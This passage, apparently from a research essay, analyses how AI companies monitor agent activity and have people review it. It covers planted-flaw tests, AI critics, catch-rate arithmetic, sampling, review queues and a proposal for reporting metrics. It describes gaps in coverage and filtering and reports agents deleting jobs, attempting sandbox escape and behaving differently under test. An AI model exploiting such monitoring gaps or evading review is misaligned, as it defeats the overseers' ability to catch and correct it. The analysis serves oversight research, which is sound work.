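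It is less clear whether feedback is necessary. Frequent planted targets raised the catch rate even without feedback, presumably because they made targets seem more common. Targets that were seldom planted showed a gain only with feedback. Students in the feedback group caught 75% of targets overall and those in the other group caught 68%, but these averages include the part of the experiment in which neither group got feedback, so some of the difference may have existed from the start.

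The apparent conflict with Caruso and colleagues, who found that feedback makes people more reluctant to flag, comes from what the feedback covers. People who get feedback on every item mostly learn that nothing was wrong, while feedback on planted flaws reminds them that there are flaws to find. It therefore makes sense to tell reviewers promptly about the planted flaws they missed, without congratulating them on each correct approval.

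Becker and colleagues cite research on real airports in which detection rose at those that had adopted the projection system compared with those that hadn't. Screeners also said the system made their job more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and detailed performance data are classified.

People who suspect a test usually do better than normal. They expect more flaws, so they flag more readily, and they have a reason to try harder. One participant in the programming study, after failing a task they felt sure of, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the second round. Being watched can also help. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which people caught more targets when a camera recorded them, although they still missed more of the rare ones.

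This makes an occasional, announced test a poor measure of ordinary work. If reviewers catch 80% of flaws in test week and 50% in other weeks, the company will report the 80%. Planting flaws all year largely avoids the problem, because reviewers then always work under test conditions. If flaws occur naturally in 0.1% of sessions and the company plants them in another 1%, reviewers will see about 11 times as many flaws as before, and any improvement in their alertness will last as long as the programme does.

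Like known-answer items, the planted flaws have to look real. When reviewers write comments instead of pressing a button, someone also has to decide whether a comment describes the planted flaw or something else. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which had researchers look for errors inserted in an AI-written paper, uses a separate matching rubric for this. Without one, a reviewer who lists many vague concerns could get credit for finding every flaw.

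### Help from AI critics

A reviewer can also ask another AI model to point out possible problems. OpenAI's experiments with such critics in 2022 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. People who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found more flaws in it than they did without them. In code, the critics found many real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with critics reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the critics did alone.

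How much a critic helps depends on what the reviewer does with its warnings. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of problems and wrongly flags 2% of good sessions, while the critic catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%. The reviewer accepts 90% of the critic's correct warnings and 20% of its false ones, and checks the sessions without warnings as before. Together they catch 82% of problems and wrongly flag 2.9% of good sessions. In 100,000 sessions with 100 problems, the critic adds 32 catches and about 900 false alarms, or about 28 false alarms for each extra problem caught. That many false alarms is worth accepting to catch a security breach, but not a spelling mistake.

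The calculation assumes that the reviewer keeps looking when the critic flags nothing. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of what the critic missed, the team catches 74%, less than the critic would have caught alone. The reviewer would still help remove false alarms, but would no longer do much to guard against the critic's failures.

Evidence from a related task suggests that this risk is real. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could check an AI system's judgements of teaching videos when some of the judgements contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught 51% of the errors in which the AI had wrongly reported something, but only 40% of those in which it had overlooked something.

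Noticing an error also didn't always lead the experts to act on it. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and only slightly fewer, 17%, where it was right. A company that measures only whether reviewers notice a problem will overestimate how often they stop it. In the programming study, too, four participants saw the silent defect and still handed in faulty code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such difficulties will grow. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who see the AI's verdict first tend to agree with it. Over the years, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses to the software, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them practice at the underlying task. Their paper argues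 from other people's research and doesn't test these remedies. In the programming study, frequent users of AI agents caught about as many defects as others, which doesn't support the claim about lost skills, but the study was too small to rule out a gradual decline.

The bias towards agreement is the easiest of these problems to reduce. A reviewer can record a verdict before seeing the critic's, as with second checks of labels, though a company might require this only for sessions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

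A company can test whether a critic helps by planting the same flaws in the outputs that two groups of reviewers check, and giving only one group the critic. The flaws should include some that the critic is known to miss. If the group with the critic catches fewer of these than the other group, its reviewers have started to assume that whatever the critic doesn't flag is fine.

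## How much work reaches a reviewer

Reviewers can catch problems only in the sessions they open, and people at the companies that build AI agents open very few. If most problems never reach a reviewer, better reviewers will help little.

### The end-to-end catch rate

To find out what share of problems a whole system catches, a company has to multiply four shares:

$$\text{catch rate} = \text{covered} \times \text{flagged} \times \text{read} \times \text{recognised}$$

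The automated monitor has to cover the session and flag the problem. A person then has to read the flagged session and recognise what is wrong.

Suppose 100 of a company's sessions last week contained a serious problem. The monitor covers 90 of them and flags 80% of those, or 72. It also flags about 10,000 harmless sessions, so people have time to read only 5% of the flags, which they pick at random. They recognise 70% of the problems they read. On average, the company catches 2.5 of the 100 problems. The table shows what happens if the company improves one thing at a time.

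| Change | Problems caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| The monitor covers every session | 2.8 |
| The monitor flags every problem it covers | 3.2 |
| Reviewers recognise every problem they read | 3.6 |
| People read 10% of the flags | 5 |
| A filter puts 80% of the flagged problems in front of people | 40 |

The limit here is how much people can read. With full coverage, a perfect monitor and perfect reviewers, the company would still catch only five problems. The filter in the last row sorts the flags so that the 500 or so sessions people read include 58 of the 72 real problems, with no extra reading time. The number of problems caught therefore depends on the share of real problems that reach a person, which can be far higher than the share of flags that do.

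A monitor that covers 99% of activity will still miss most problems if they happen mainly in the other 1%. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog summary for security specialists, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of its sub-agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

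### What the companies report

Pistillo and colleagues used the companies' voluntary reports to estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. Most of these researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the monitors that watch them. They calculate that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

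Anthropic also reports that the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. People therefore read at most one transcript in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because a session at one may be much longer than a transcript at the other.

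In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained how it selects the 50. One AI monitor reads the agent's output, including its reasoning, and covers all extended reasoning from the most common agent software. A second monitor also reads the prompts, but mostly covers samples: 25% of the exchanges in which those common agents take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. A further stage filters out common false alarms, removing 95% of the second monitor's flags, and summarises what remains. Researchers then read the most worrying cases.

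The sampling percentages apply to single exchanges, and a session can contain many. If Anthropic samples exchanges independently, a session with ten actions has a 94% chance of at least one check at the 25% rate. At 0.2%, a session with 100 exchanges has only an 18% chance. ai.rud.is lists the same rates from the August report and notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

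Several layers of software thus selected the 50 transcripts that appeared worst. Like any risk-based sample, these transcripts can't show how often problems occur.

By April, Anthropic had tested the filter only on a small scale, by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic. The filter passed on four. With so few transcripts, the true share of such transcripts it passes on could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In ordinary use, the monitors flagged two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted many jobs on a cluster, but the filter didn't pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter prioritises more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

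Older contact-centre programmes checked 2 to 5% of calls, at least 20,000 times the share of transcripts that people read at Anthropic. A sample's size matters far more than its share of the whole, so this comparison makes Anthropic look worse than it should. Fifty transcripts a week is about 217 a month, not far below the 270 calls a month that a contact-centre auditor checks for 54 workers. An agent's session probably also takes longer to check than a call because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a reviewer may have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool use and exchanges with other components. The more important difference is that the call centre picks its calls at random and looks for fairly common errors.

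### Sampling what the monitor didn't flag

Reading flagged sessions shows people how many of the monitor's alarms are false, but they also have to read unflagged sessions to learn how many problems it misses.

Video and image platforms already do something similar. YouTube estimates what share of views goes to videos that break its rules. Its software gives most videos a risk score, and reviewers judge random views from four score ranges and from videos that have no score yet. YouTube explains in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that sampling gives it a fuller view of content its systems might be missing.

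*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google paid for, gives the rate as 0.18% in early 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. To get that precision, YouTube checks thousands of views a day. In Barnett's worked example, a day's sample has 4,000 views, and the lowest-risk group makes up about half of the sample but 80% of all views. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 6,800 views picked at random.

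Serious misbehaviour by agents is probably much rarer than 0.18%. If one session in 10,000 contains a problem and the monitor flags 80% of these, about one unflagged session in 50,000 contains a problem. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, people have to read about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,s}$$

unflagged sessions, where $p$ is the share with a problem and $s$ is the reviewer's own catch rate. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same reasoning to plan reviews of AI test records. To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, reviewers who catch 80% of violations need about 75 records with no violation found, while software that catches half needs about 120. For one problem in 50,000 and a reviewer who catches half, the answer is 300,000 sessions. At 50 a week, that would take 115 years.

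False alarms are a problem here, as in any audit for rare errors. In the sample of 300,000 sessions, a reviewer who wrongly flags 0.1% of good sessions would raise about 300 false alarms and catch only three real problems. Someone therefore has to recheck every apparent miss before the company counts it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often users see forbidden content. To get more from its sample, Pinterest picks risky items more often and weights the results to correct for this. An AI company could do the same with its monitor's suspicion scores. For example, 200 of 10 million unflagged sessions might contain a problem, with 150 of those 200 among the 100,000 sessions the monitor came closest to flagging. A perfect reviewer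 would have to read about 2,000 sessions from this group to be 95% sure of finding a problem, but nearly 600,000 from the rest. The method is therefore much better at finding problems the monitor nearly flagged than problems the monitor confidently passed.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily sample, with experts' labels as the reference. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. An AI company could afford very large samples at that price, but a model with the same blind spots as the monitor would miss the same bad sessions.

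Having people read a small random sample is still worthwhile, because it can reveal a fairly common problem that nobody set the monitor to detect. Suppose reviewers read 50 random unflagged sessions a week for a year and catch half of the problems in them. If they find none, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one unflagged session in 430 contains a problem.

Anthropic did some checking of this kind on the AI models that monitor training and score its tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and picked a substantial minority of these at random, by text search, or in other ways that didn't depend on the models' scores. They did not find many important misses. Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts, but at ten minutes each, researchers could read only a few hundred in that time, which is too few to find rare problems.

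### Queues, delays and surges

If each flag took ten minutes to read, about 420 full-time reviewers could read all of Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week. Outsourcing firms run operations of that size, but few of their workers could follow an agent's research code. Outsourcing the work would also mean showing outsiders some of Anthropic's most confidential work. If a filter removed 95% of the flags first, about 21 reviewers could read the rest. So the figure of 50 a week probably reflects how many flags Anthropic thinks are worth reading as well as how many it could review.

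A review team also needs spare capacity, because flags don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where arrivals are random and reading times vary widely, the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of flags the team can read in a week and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. A team that can read 50 a week takes half a working day on average if 40 arrive. If 49 arrive, it takes a full week, even though the team can in principle keep up. Once more than 50 a week arrive, the backlog keeps growing.

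Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor or a shorter queue would not have helped much. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is newly in use.

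The delay can be much longer where no monitor is running. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office notes that, by the company's own account, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its model evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had acknowledged in its April risk update that its monitoring didn't cover most evaluations.

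Some actions need to be stopped immediately, before a person can review them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that monitors for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the agent has already stopped when the reviewer starts, a queue does less harm. But the classifier works only for behaviour that someone has thought to define, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

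A surge of flags could overwhelm even a team that normally keeps up. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They concede that people could probably work faster in an emergency. Many of those flags would probably share a cause, so a team could read a few of each kind and stop the agents responsible. A more realistic danger is that a flag about an unrelated problem goes unread in the backlog.

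### Whether more review can lower safety

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that groups of agents can fail, including oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. A stronger claim is that sending reviewers more items can make a system less safe.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this in a simulation of a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of $C$ items. After that, each further item lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. For item number $\ell$, the chance is

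$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\,\max(0,\;\ell-C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action if it is the 45th they see, and a 20% chance if it is the 65th or later. Suppose there are 125 actions, ten of them dangerous, and software can pick out 25 that include eight of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer sees only those 25, they catch all eight. If they see all 125 in random order, they catch about five of the ten.

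Turan ran the model on 125 proposed agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, whereas sending every action let 39% through. With capacities of 10 and 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions.

Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption. The formula also leaves out any recovery during breaks. The order of the items matters too, because if the reviewer in the example read the 25 most suspicious actions first, reading the other 100 could only add catches. A company can sort sessions that it reviews afterwards, so the risk is greater when agents wait for approval as they work and requests arrive in no useful order.

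### Apollo's proposal

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report two measures of human review. The first is the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. Companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all agent activity, including the parts their monitors don't cover. The second is the time from an agent's action to the fix. If a surge of flags lengthened that time, governments would have a warning that reviewers were falling behind.

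Apollo has planted failures in real agent sessions to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo might benefit if governments required more tests like its own, but Anthropic's April document supports Apollo's account. The test with five transcripts covered only the filter, and Anthropic had not tried transcripts designed to deceive the whole system.

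A planted-flaw test is most useful if the company records how far each flaw gets. With the filter in the earlier example, the monitor would cover 90 of 100 planted flaws and flag 72, and people would read 58 and catch 40. The company would know its overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points and could see at which steps the other 60 were missed. It could also estimate how many real problems occur. If reviewers found four real problems in a month, there were probably about ten, assuming real problems are as easy to catch as planted ones.

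One objection to planting flaws is that someone has to write realistic ones, track them and remove them before they do damage, since a planted back door that got into a product would be a real security hole. Staff may also spend hours investigating a planted flaw. The extra reading is a smaller burden, because 58 flaws spread over a year would add only about one session a week to the usual 50.

Making the tests realistic is harder. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate detection, because AI models, like people, behave differently when they suspect a test. A company could also choose easy flaws, so it would be better to let outsiders choose them. Even outsiders, though, can plant only flaws they can imagine. Publishing the flaws that got through could teach future models how to avoid detection, and Anthropic already withholds some details of its monitoring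 for this reason. Companies could publish overall detection rates and give the details only to government.

The time measure is cheaper to collect but easy to misread. If a company counts only the flags that people read, it can improve its average time by leaving the difficult ones unread. When people read only one flag in 2,000, the average excludes almost all flags. Companies should therefore also report how many flags nobody reads. Pistillo and colleagues suggest separate counts and times for flags that AI agents resolve without a person.
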